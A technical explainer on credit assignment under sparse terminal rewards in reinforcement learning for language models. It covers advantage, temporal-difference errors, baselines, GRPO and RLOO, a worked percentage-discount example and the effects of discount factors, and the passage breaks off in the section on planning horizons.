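# Credit assignment under sparse terminal rewards: discounting, value models and intermediate rewards

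## The problem and the quantities it involves

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions with good results more probable. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions produced the result. This is fairly easy when a reward immediately follows every action, but difficult when the reward is sparse and terminal, meaning that it is zero at every step except the last.

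Training a language model on mathematics problems is a typical current example. The model writes several thousand tokens of working (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and ends with an answer. A checking program compares the answer with the correct one and returns 1 for right or 0 for wrong. It returns 0 whether one line contains a slip and the rest is sound or the whole approach was hopeless from the first sentence. The training algorithm must use only that number and the text to determine whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the probability of each token. Training on worked examples does not have this problem, because the correct next token is known at every position.

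In 1961 Marvin Minsky asked how a program learning a game such as chess or checkers could divide the credit for a win among the vast number of internal decisions that led to it. He thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another, and that machines of that kind were weak problem-solvers. Richard Sutton addressed the part of the problem that concerns time in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), he described a way of learning from the difference between one prediction and the next, whereas conventional methods compared each prediction with the final outcome.

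Temporal credit assignment means working out which moment mattered to the outcome. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set aside structural credit assignment, which divides credit among the parameters inside a neural network, and multi-agent credit assignment, which divides it among several agents.

Credit assignment also differs from exploration, which concerns whether the learner ever meets a success. The two are easily confused because sparse rewards make both hard. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, treats them as separate parts of an algorithm's design. They are separate because better credit assignment helps only once the attempts include both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem once in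 a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of containing a success. In nearly every batch, all the rewards are 0, so even a perfect rule for dividing credit has none to divide.

### States, actions and returns

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, with $T$ steps numbered 0 to $T-1$. At step $t$ the learner is in a *state* $s_t$, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. The learner takes an *action* $a_t$, then receives a reward $r_t$ and enters a new state $s_{t+1}$. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ is the adjustable parameters of the network that computes it.

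The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Yang and colleagues give 1 as the common setting for language models, since their episodes have finite length, and the formulas and numbers below use $\gamma = 1$ unless the symbol appears. With a sparse terminal reward $R$ and no discounting, the sum reduces to $G_t = R$ at every step. Every token of a failed solution, for example, has a return of 0. The credit assignment problem is that the return does not distinguish between the steps of an episode, so any distinction has to come from another source.

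### Value, advantage and the temporal-difference error

That somewhere else is usually an expectation. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state if the current policy carries on from there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is simply the probability of ending with a right answer. A value of 0.8 halfway through a solution means that, of many fresh completions sampled from that point, about 80% would succeed. The *action value* fixes the next action as well. It is the reward for that action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the states that may follow:

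$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\big]$$

The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. The average advantage over the actions the policy would take in that state is zero, so some actions can have a positive advantage only if others have a negative one.

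Subtracting the state's value from the action value removes credit from actions that make no difference to the outcome, though it leaves the ranking of actions in each state unchanged. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but the first choice alone determines whether the episode earns 1 or 0. After the right first choice, every later action has an action value of 1, so using action value to measure credit would give those actions as much credit as the first. Their advantage is 0, because the alternatives would have done just as well.

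The field has no agreed definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues compare ten candidate measures, including advantage, and describe a trade-off between how well a measure guides policy improvement and how easily an algorithm can learn it from experience. A measure of true causal influence would stay reliable when conditions change, but it is very hard to learn from observed episodes. Advantage is easier to learn, and the standard training update uses it. From here on, "credit" means advantage unless otherwise stated.

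The last quantity is the *temporal-difference error*, which is the reward at a step plus the discounted value after it, minus the value before it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

By convention the value after the final step is 0, because no reward can follow. If $V$ is the true value and the action fully determines the next state, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage. If chance also affects the next state, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage only on average, and any single $\delta_t$ partly reflects luck. In practice the true value is unknown. A *value model*, or critic, is a network trained to predict it, and its errors carry over into $\delta_t$.

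### How credit enters the policy update

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. To see where credit comes in, write $J$ as a sum over all possible episodes $\tau$, each with its probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ and its reward $R(\tau)$. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest, is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\,\big]$$

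The second equality uses the identity $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each new state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

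The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more probable. The reward is the weight on that direction. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, uses exactly this weight, and Yang and colleagues describe the result as unbiased but high in variance: right on average over many episodes, and very noisy in any one of them. The same average results if the advantage replaces the reward. Writing $d_t$ for the direction at step $t$,

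$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, d_t\Big]$$

Following this *policy gradient* makes each action more or less probable in proportion to how much better or worse than average it was. Most methods in use try to approximate the gradient in this form, and they differ mainly in what they substitute for $A^\pi$.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

There are two common ways to divide a language model's work into steps. At the level of tokens, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes the transitions deterministic, unlike those of most reinforcement learning problems. The only randomness is in the model's choice of token. So at this level, the change in true value when a token is added is that token's advantage, with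 no noise from random transitions.

The level of turns suits a model that works as an agent, for instance one that repairs software by reading files and running tests. An action is now one complete output of the model, and the environment then returns a response, such as the result of a tool call. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, formulates this as a partially observable process. The true state includes things the model has not seen, such as the contents of a file it never opened, and the environment's response can vary between runs. An agent may issue a sensible command and get a network failure back, which lowers its chance of success even though the command didn't cause the failure. Zhang notes that credit assignment then has two layers, identifying the critical turn and identifying the critical tokens within it.

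The token level and the turn level are consistent. If we record the value after every token of a turn, the changes from token to token add up to the change over the whole output, and the environment's response then changes the value again. A method can therefore use large or small steps and still measure the same quantity, though with large steps we can't see how the value changed within each step.

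The lengths involved have grown by more than two orders of magnitude in a few years. The following figures come from Zhang.

| Kind of task | Typical length of an episode |
|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | about 500 tokens |
| Hard competition mathematics | 10,000 to over 30,000 tokens |
| Tasks for agents | 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a competition exam from that year. In one reported setup for SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the episode is. Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then takes dozens of correct actions. If the algorithm weights the whole episode by its result, it penalizes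 the correct actions as much as the mistake.

### A worked example

A three-step solution illustrates the quantities. Its values are invented, and each step is a segment of reasoning rather than a token. The problem is: "A coat costs 150 euros. A shop takes 20% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. What does the coat cost now?" The right answer is 108 euros. The value at the start is 0.5, meaning the model would solve the problem in half of its attempts. In this attempt it writes the following.

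| Step | What the model writes | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% off 150 leaves 120 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | A further 10% is 15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 120 − 15 = 105 | 0.2 | 0 (episode over, reward 0) | −0.2 |

The second step calculates the 10% on the original price instead of the reduced one. The value falls to 0.2 rather than 0 because the model would still correct the error in one attempt out of five.

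The credits are the temporal-difference errors under the true values, and they sum to −0.5. This is no accident. When one adds up the differences between successive values, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \delta_t = R - V(s_0) = 0 - 0.5$$

The total credit to divide among the steps is the difference between the result and the starting value, as when an attempt with even odds of success fails. The intermediate values determine each step's share. If the starting value is correct, the total will be correct even when the intermediate values are wrong, so a correct total is not evidence that the shares are correct.

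The first step earns positive credit even though the episode failed, because the model's chances of success were better after it than before. The third step contains no arithmetical error, yet it receives −0.2 because it was the last opportunity to correct the mistake in step 2 and the model did not take it. A human marker who looked for the first mistake would put all the blame on step 2. Advantage will differ from a marker's judgement of whether a line is correct wherever a model can recover from its errors or fail to.

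Credit also depends on the policy. Suppose that from the state after step 1 the model makes the 10% mistake one time in five, and otherwise takes a correct second step with a value of 0.95. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which matches the table. If training then improves the model's checking so that it recovers from the mistake 60% of the time, the value after the mistake rises to 0.6, the value after step 1 rises to 0.88, and the credit for the same wrong sentence changes from −0.6 to −0.28. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the general point with a key and a door. Picking up the key has no value under a policy that never goes on to open the door. Credit estimates become inaccurate as the policy changes, so an algorithm has to keep updating them.

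### Two uses of a value estimate

The formula for the temporal-difference error uses the value function twice. It subtracts the value before the step as a *baseline*, and adds the value after the step in place of an outcome that the algorithm has not yet observed or does not use. This second use is called *bootstrapping*. An error in the value estimate has very different consequences in the two uses.

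A baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the state, and not on the action, cannot shift the average update. Its contribution in a given state is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. This holds for any baseline, including a very bad one. A bad baseline merely removes less noise, or in extreme cases adds some. Bootstrapping has no such protection. The value after the step depends on the action, so an error in it changes the average itself.

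The first step of the worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose the good first step, after which the value is 0.8, or a poor one, after which the value is 0.2. A single parameter $x$ sets the probability of the good step to $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so the two steps are equally likely when $x = 0$. At that point, $\nabla_x \log \pi$ is +0.5 for the good step and −0.5 for the poor one, and the true gradient is 0.15. The table gives the mean and variance of the update from one episode for five choices of weight.

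| Weight on the first step | Mean update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Return, no baseline | 0.15 | 0.103 |
| Return minus 0.5 (correct baseline) | 0.15 | 0.040 |
| Return minus 0.3 (wrong baseline) | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| True value after the step, minus 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Same, but the value model predicts 0.1 after the good step | −0.025 | 0.031 |

The correct baseline removes about 60% of the variance, and the wrong one still removes about half. Bootstrapping from the true value removes all of the noise, because what happens in steps 2 and 3 no longer affects the weight on step 1. But if the value model badly underrates the good step, the average update changes sign, and training makes the good step less likely. Averaging over more episodes would not fix this, because it reduces the variance but not the error in the mean.

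Bootstrapping lowers variance but introduces bias, as Pignatelli and colleagues note. A parameter, λ, can set how much an algorithm relies on the value model and how much on the observed result. Pignatelli and colleagues add that long episodes sometimes make bootstrapping necessary, because limits on computation and memory make it impractical to wait for complete returns. When text is judged only at the end, training usually runs each episode to completion, so the real outcome is available. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all current methods for language models rely on full observed returns and have left bootstrapping largely unexplored.

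## Giving every step the same credit

A learner can give every token in an attempt the same credit instead of dividing the credit among steps. It samples several attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and applies the difference to every token of that attempt. This doesn't require a value model or any way to evaluate intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value model dominate current language model training.

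### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

Suppose the model makes $K$ attempts at one prompt, and attempt $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and earns the reward $R_i$. The direction that makes the whole attempt more probable is the sum of the directions for its tokens:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The update is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i\,\psi_i$, where $A_i$ is a single number for attempt $i$. REINFORCE and its two best-known variants differ in how they compute $A_i$. In the table, $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

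| Algorithm | Weight $A_i$ on every token of attempt $i$ |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $R_i$ |
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | $R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$ |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | $(R_i - \bar R)\,/\,\sigma$ |

RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the others. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to Kool and colleagues (2019) and likens this baseline to a value function without parameters, re-estimated at each training step. DeepSeekMath (2024) introduced GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1 made it popular.

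A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, but RLOO's baseline also depends on the luck of the other attempts. The result still holds, because the model samples the attempts independently. Writing $b_i$ for the baseline,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_i\,\psi_i\,] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\psi_i] = 0$$

The first equality requires the independence. The second holds because $\psi_i$ averages to zero, for the same reason as with a single action. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a more general sufficient condition: a baseline may use any information that is independent of the current token, given the text before it. A reference solution meets this condition, but the checker's verdict on the same attempt does not, since the current token may have influenced it.

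GRPO's group mean breaks this condition, because it includes the attempt's own reward. The damage is slight. Separating $R_i$ from the rest of the mean gives

$$R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)$$

The centred reward in GRPO is therefore RLOO's weight times $(K-1)/K$. With eight attempts, the average update is seven eighths of the true gradient and points the same way, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

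### Dividing by the standard deviation and by the length

GRPO's division by $\sigma$ does more than rescale the update, because $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update for that prompt is then

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

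GRPO thus maximizes a transformed success rate rather than the success rate itself. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, attribute this result to Davis and Recht (2025). *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that without the division, the estimate is proportional to an unbiased one. The factor multiplying $\nabla_\theta\,p$ is 2 when the model succeeds in half of its attempts, 3.3 when it succeeds in 10% or 90%, and 10 when it succeeds in 1% or 99%. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore count for more than in the plain policy gradient.

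Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of reward differences within a group. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) gives the example of a group in which one attempt scores 0.001 and the rest score 0. After standardization, the attempts get the same weights as if that one had scored 1.

The version of GRPO that Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) give in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* also divides each attempt's sum over tokens by its length, $T_i$. A failed attempt with a weight of −1 then contributes −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but −0.0001 if it has 10,000. Tokens in long failures are therefore penalized less than those in short failures, and tokens in short successes are reinforced more than those in long successes. Since the length depends on what the model writes, this division also changes the average direction of the update. Venkatraman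 and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which doesn't change the relative weights of its tokens.

GRPO usually also limits how far the policy moves, in two ways. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of attempts, and it clips the change in each token's probability, so that a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the favoured direction. It also adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference policy. Neither method assigns credit to a step according to its effect on the result.

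### The coat problem under uniform credit

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the coat problem and four succeed, so the group mean is 0.5. The failed attempt from the worked example has a reward of 0, so its centred weight is −0.5. RLOO subtracts the mean of the other seven attempts instead, and four of those succeeded, so the weight is −4/7, or about −0.571. The centred weight is seven eighths of the RLOO weight. The table uses the true starting value as the baseline and leaves out the division by $\sigma$, which would double the weight here.

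| Step | True credit | Weight in this attempt | Average weight over all attempts that contain this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20% off 150 leaves 120 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2. A further 10% is 15 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3. 120 − 15 = 105 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Uniform credit gives each of the three steps the full −0.5, so the good first step becomes less probable along with the mistake. Under Minsky's equal shares, the credits for the three steps would add up to −0.5.

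Averaging over many attempts corrects this. The model succeeds in 80% of the attempts that start with the good first step, so the step receives +0.5 in those and −0.5 in the other 20%. The average is +0.3, which is the step's true credit.

The second step has an average weight of −0.3, but its true credit is −0.6. The correct second step, whose value is 0.95, has an average weight of +0.45, but its true credit is +0.15. Both weights are too high by 0.3, the amount by which the value had already risen before the model chose its second step. Because this offset is the same for every action in that state, it acts as a baseline and contributes zero to the average update. The same holds at step 3, where every weight is too low by 0.3.

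Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, conclude from this mismatch that GRPO is inherently a method for single-turn tasks. They show that its advantage estimate at a later turn differs from the true advantage by the rewards already received plus the change in value since the start, and they call this difference a bias that grows with the number of turns. The formula is right, but both terms are fixed before the model chooses its next action, so they cancel in the average update in the same way, and the extra turns make the update noisier without biasing its direction.

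In long texts the same state almost never occurs twice, so the averaging has to happen through the network's shared parameters. For example, attempts at two different problems both adjust the model's tendency to check which price a percentage refers to. Some methods, however, look for states that recur within a group of attempts and compare the attempts that pass through them.

### How the noise grows

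Suppose an episode consists of $T$ independent choices between two equally likely options. Each choice has its own parameter, and only the first choice affects the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the weight is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, and the direction for each choice is +0.5 or −0.5. At the first choice, the weight and direction always have the same sign, so the update is always +0.25. At every other choice, the signs match half the time, so the update is +0.25 or −0.25 with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.0625.

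The noise from the irrelevant choices therefore has a total variance of $0.0625\,(T-1)$, while the squared length of the true gradient stays at 0.0625. Averaging over $N$ episodes divides the variance by $N$, so the learner needs about $T-1$ episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With 10,000 choices, it needs about 10,000 episodes. Using the true advantages would give a gradient estimate of 0.25 for the first choice and 0 for all the others, with no noise.

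Language models do better than this because, as Asadulaev and colleagues note, a pretrained model is fairly certain of most of its tokens. For a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the mean squared size of the direction is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.0099 when one option has a probability of 99%. The noise grows with the number of uncertain choices in a text, which is smaller than the number of tokens but still grows as tasks get longer.

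### Groups that teach nothing

If all $K$ attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the group mean and every weight is 0. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% of the time when the model solves half its attempts, 43% when it solves 10% or 90% of them, and 92% when it solves 1% or 99%. Mishra and colleagues see this as a natural curriculum, since learning concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. The learning signal also fades as the model improves and more groups succeed on every attempt.

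Larger groups are more likely to contain both outcomes, but a fixed number of attempts then covers fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues derive an optimal group size by balancing the error from sampling fewer prompts against the error from estimating each baseline from fewer attempts. When Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a language model, on grade-school mathematics with groups of two, four or eight attempts, the contributions to the update lay mostly along about two directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups, so the added attempts evidently improved the estimate even though they added few new directions.

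In one of Kaddour's experiments, discarding the uninformative groups raised GRPO's final error from 6.3% to 29.7%. The algorithm took several gradient steps on each batch. Once the first step had changed the policy, the KL penalty on the uninformative groups pulled it back towards the policy that generated the data. These groups can therefore stabilize training even though they contain no information about which attempt was better.

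### A test with one reward at the end

Kaddour tested several of these algorithms on a task where the model earns a reward only if its whole output is right. A small transformer, trained from scratch, had to transform a sequence made up of two distinct symbols, for instance by reversing it. A random output has a 1 in 128 chance of being right at length 7, and a 1 in 1,024 chance at length 10. GRPO and Kaddour's own method, TPO, each made eight attempts at each of 100 prompts per round of training.

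TPO first computes what the probabilities of the eight attempts ought to become. It multiplies each attempt's old probability $p_i^{\text{old}}$ by the exponential of its standardized score $u_i$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{old}}\,e^{u_i}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{old}}\,e^{u_j}}$$

It then trains the policy to match these targets. The weight on attempt $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the attempt's current probability relative to the other seven. The update therefore stops when the policy reaches the target. GRPO's weights stay fixed over the repeated steps on a batch, apart from clipping.

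The comparison also included PPO (proximal policy optimization), whose clipping GRPO uses, and DG, which scales each update according to how surprising the action was. PPO usually has a value model, but Kaddour classes it as a method without one, so the test does not show whether value models help. The table shows the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training each method on the same number of prompts.

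| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |
| DG | 33.8 | 58.8 | over 95 | over 95 |

PPO and DG make one attempt per prompt, so Kaddour also ran a comparison with equal numbers of attempts. TPO again had the lowest error at each length. Its error rose from 1.8% to 19.0%, while GRPO's rose from 9.6% to 48.7%. The group methods' settings appear to be the same in both comparisons, so the difference between TPO's error rates at length 10 (7.4% and 19.0%) suggests a good deal of variation between runs, though that difference is smaller than TPO's lead over GRPO.

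TPO gives every token of an attempt the same weight, just as GRPO does, so its advantage over GRPO must come from how it uses the few successes it finds rather than from better credit assignment within an episode. A learner that does badly under a terminal reward may therefore be making poor use of its few successes as well as assigning credit poorly.

Removing the KL penalty was ruinous, and Kaddour calls it GRPO's main stabilizer under sparse reward. Yet according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), much of the code for training reasoning models turns KL penalties off. A difference in reference policy makes these easier to reconcile. DeepSeekMath penalized distance from a separate reference model, whereas Kaddour's GRPO penalizes distance from the policy that generated the current batch. At the first gradient step, that distance and the penalty's gradient are both zero,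 so the penalty affects only later steps. The result is therefore more relevant to the risk of taking several steps on one batch without a penalty than to the use of reference models.

Kaddour also compared TPO and GRPO on two language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, with 16 attempts per prompt. On grade-school mathematics, both methods ended at about 85 to 87%. On a graph-colouring task, TPO reached about 0.96 with both models, while GRPO reached 0.81 with one and stayed near zero for 300 steps with the other. Kaddour leaves larger models and harder benchmarks to future work.

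### Why it works without a value model

Asadulaev and colleagues ask why these methods succeed on long texts when classical theory predicts they will fail to assign credit. They propose that the value information is still present in the backward pass, which works back through the network to compute how each parameter should change.

The argument starts from an idealized episode in which states and actions are continuous and every step, including the reward, is differentiable. The return then has a derivative with respect to the state at any step. The average of that derivative is the *value gradient*, which gives the direction in which to move the state to raise the expected return. Under a further assumption about how the policy adds noise to its actions, the ordinary policy gradient has the same average as an update computed from these derivatives.

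Real tokens are discrete, so no derivative passes through sampling. But in a transformer, attention also connects later positions to earlier ones, and attention is differentiable. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that the backward pass sends an approximate value gradient through attention, and that the part of the gradient this misses is small where the next token is nearly certain.

The step from the idealized case to GRPO is weak. The paper applies its equivalence to a term that multiplies GRPO's weight by the reward at the same token. With a sparse terminal reward, this product is 0 at every token except the last, so the equivalence is trivial for the earlier tokens, whose credit is in question. GRPO's actual update does not multiply the weight by the reward at each token.

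The signal that GRPO does send backwards also has a simpler description. If $h_t$ is the network's internal state at position $t$, $J$ is the derivative of the next internal state with respect to it, and $A$ is the attempt's weight, their recursion for the signal is

$$\hat\lambda_t = A\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial h_t} + J^{\top}\hat\lambda_{t+1}$$

With $A = 1$, the backward pass is the same as in ordinary training to imitate the text. Its gradients measure how earlier internal states affect the probability of later tokens, but not how they affect the chance of a right answer. In the coat problem, GRPO would compute the same update from this attempt if the value after step 1 were 0.2 instead of 0.8, as long as the text, the parameters and the group's rewards didn't change. The error bound is also loosest at the tokens where the model is undecided, which are where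 credit matters most.

The experiments by Asadulaev and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because each answer is a single token and there are no earlier steps among which to assign credit. They trained 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to copy one of four labels, with the probability of the right label as the reward. They call this set-up "controlled and partially toy-like". Their predictor had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from training.

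Zhou and colleagues offer a less surprising explanation. They analyse a simplified GRPO without the division by $\sigma$, and show that its update is an average over pairs of attempts:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(\psi_i - \psi_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

Each pair makes the better attempt more probable relative to the worse one. The paper compares this update with that of an ideal algorithm that knows the true value of the prompt. The ideal algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and GRPO's additional error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. The paper considers the difference negligible with the 64 attempts per prompt that DeepSeekMath used. Under the further assumption that the squared length of $\psi$ is uncorrelated with the reward, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt does better in large groups.

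This explains the group mean's success without assuming any hidden value signal, but the ideal algorithm in the comparison has very little information. In the coat problem, it would have the starting value of 0.5 but not the later values of 0.8 and 0.2, so it would also give −0.5 to all three steps.

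## What a discount factor does

Under uniform credit, all three steps of the failed coat attempt had the same weight. A discount factor below 1 makes the weights differ, and it does so without a value model or any judgement of what a step contains. With a sparse terminal reward $R$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-1-t}\,R$$

The last step has the full return, and each earlier step has a slightly smaller one. How much smaller depends only on how far the step is from the end.

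### Reasons for discounting

Discounting keeps the return finite even when rewards continue forever. Without it, an endless process that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 2 both have infinite returns, so their returns don't show which is better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are 100 and 200. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that values are always well defined when $\gamma$ is below 1, whereas $\gamma = 1$ requires episodes of finite expected length. A text with a token limit meets that requirement.

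A discount factor can also represent the probability that an episode survives each step. A reward $k$ steps away then arrives with probability $\gamma^k$, which is the weight that discounting gives it. For a robot that breaks down on 1% of its steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ is the probability that it survives a step.

Sometimes people discount because they want results sooner. Suppose one policy solves a task 60% of the time and takes 500 steps, while another solves it 90% of the time and takes 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the faster policy scores about 0.36 and the more reliable one 0.33, so discounting reverses their ranking. When the reward is negative, the same discount factor encourages delay. If failure earns −1 and success earns 0, a late failure scores better than an early one.

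Discounting also reduces variance, at least when rewards arrive throughout the episode. If each of 1,000 rewards carries independent noise with a variance of 1, the undiscounted return has a variance of 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the variance is about 50. Discounting doesn't help in the same way with a single terminal reward, because it multiplies the return at a given number of steps before the end by a constant, which shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

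The last reason to discount is that the learner's model may be inaccurate. A learner that plans with an estimated model of its environment, or relies on a value model, makes larger errors the further ahead it predicts. A lower discount factor gives distant predictions less weight.

### The effective horizon

The *effective horizon* is the total weight that discounting gives to a reward of 1 at every step:

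$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ removes the first term, so $\gamma S = S - 1$ and

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is also the average length of an episode that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, and a reward $H$ steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight, because $(1 - 1/H)^H$ is close to $1/e$ when $H$ is large. The table shows the share of its weight that a final reward keeps at different delays.

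| γ | Effective horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The zeros stand for fractions smaller than $10^{-43}$. To keep half of a reward over 10,000 steps, $\gamma$ has to be about 0.99993.

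### Discounting the goal or only the training

If early results are worth more than late ones, or the process can break down, the goal is discounted and the discount factor is part of the problem. More often, the goal is undiscounted and the discount factor is a training setting that can be changed if another value gives better results. It is usually clear which case applies from how results are reported. For example, the share of problems solved is an undiscounted score because it doesn't depend on when each answer came.

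Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, regard the undiscounted return as the real objective in most applications. Their example is simulated robot control, where episodes often last 1,000 steps but the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100. They report that raising $\gamma$ to at least 0.999 to cover the full episode rarely works well. They suggest that the estimates may become noisier, and that the values of different actions may become so similar that a network has trouble telling them apart.

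In theory, every finite problem has some discount factor below 1 that is high enough that the best undiscounted policy remains optimal, a property related to Blackwell optimality. But a learner with limited data may do better with a lower discount factor.

### A shorter horizon as protection against overfitting

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem, from the guidance discount factor, which the planner may choose. The planner estimates from limited data how actions change the state, then finds the best policy for the estimated environment under the guidance factor. They judge that policy by its performance in the true environment under the evaluation factor.

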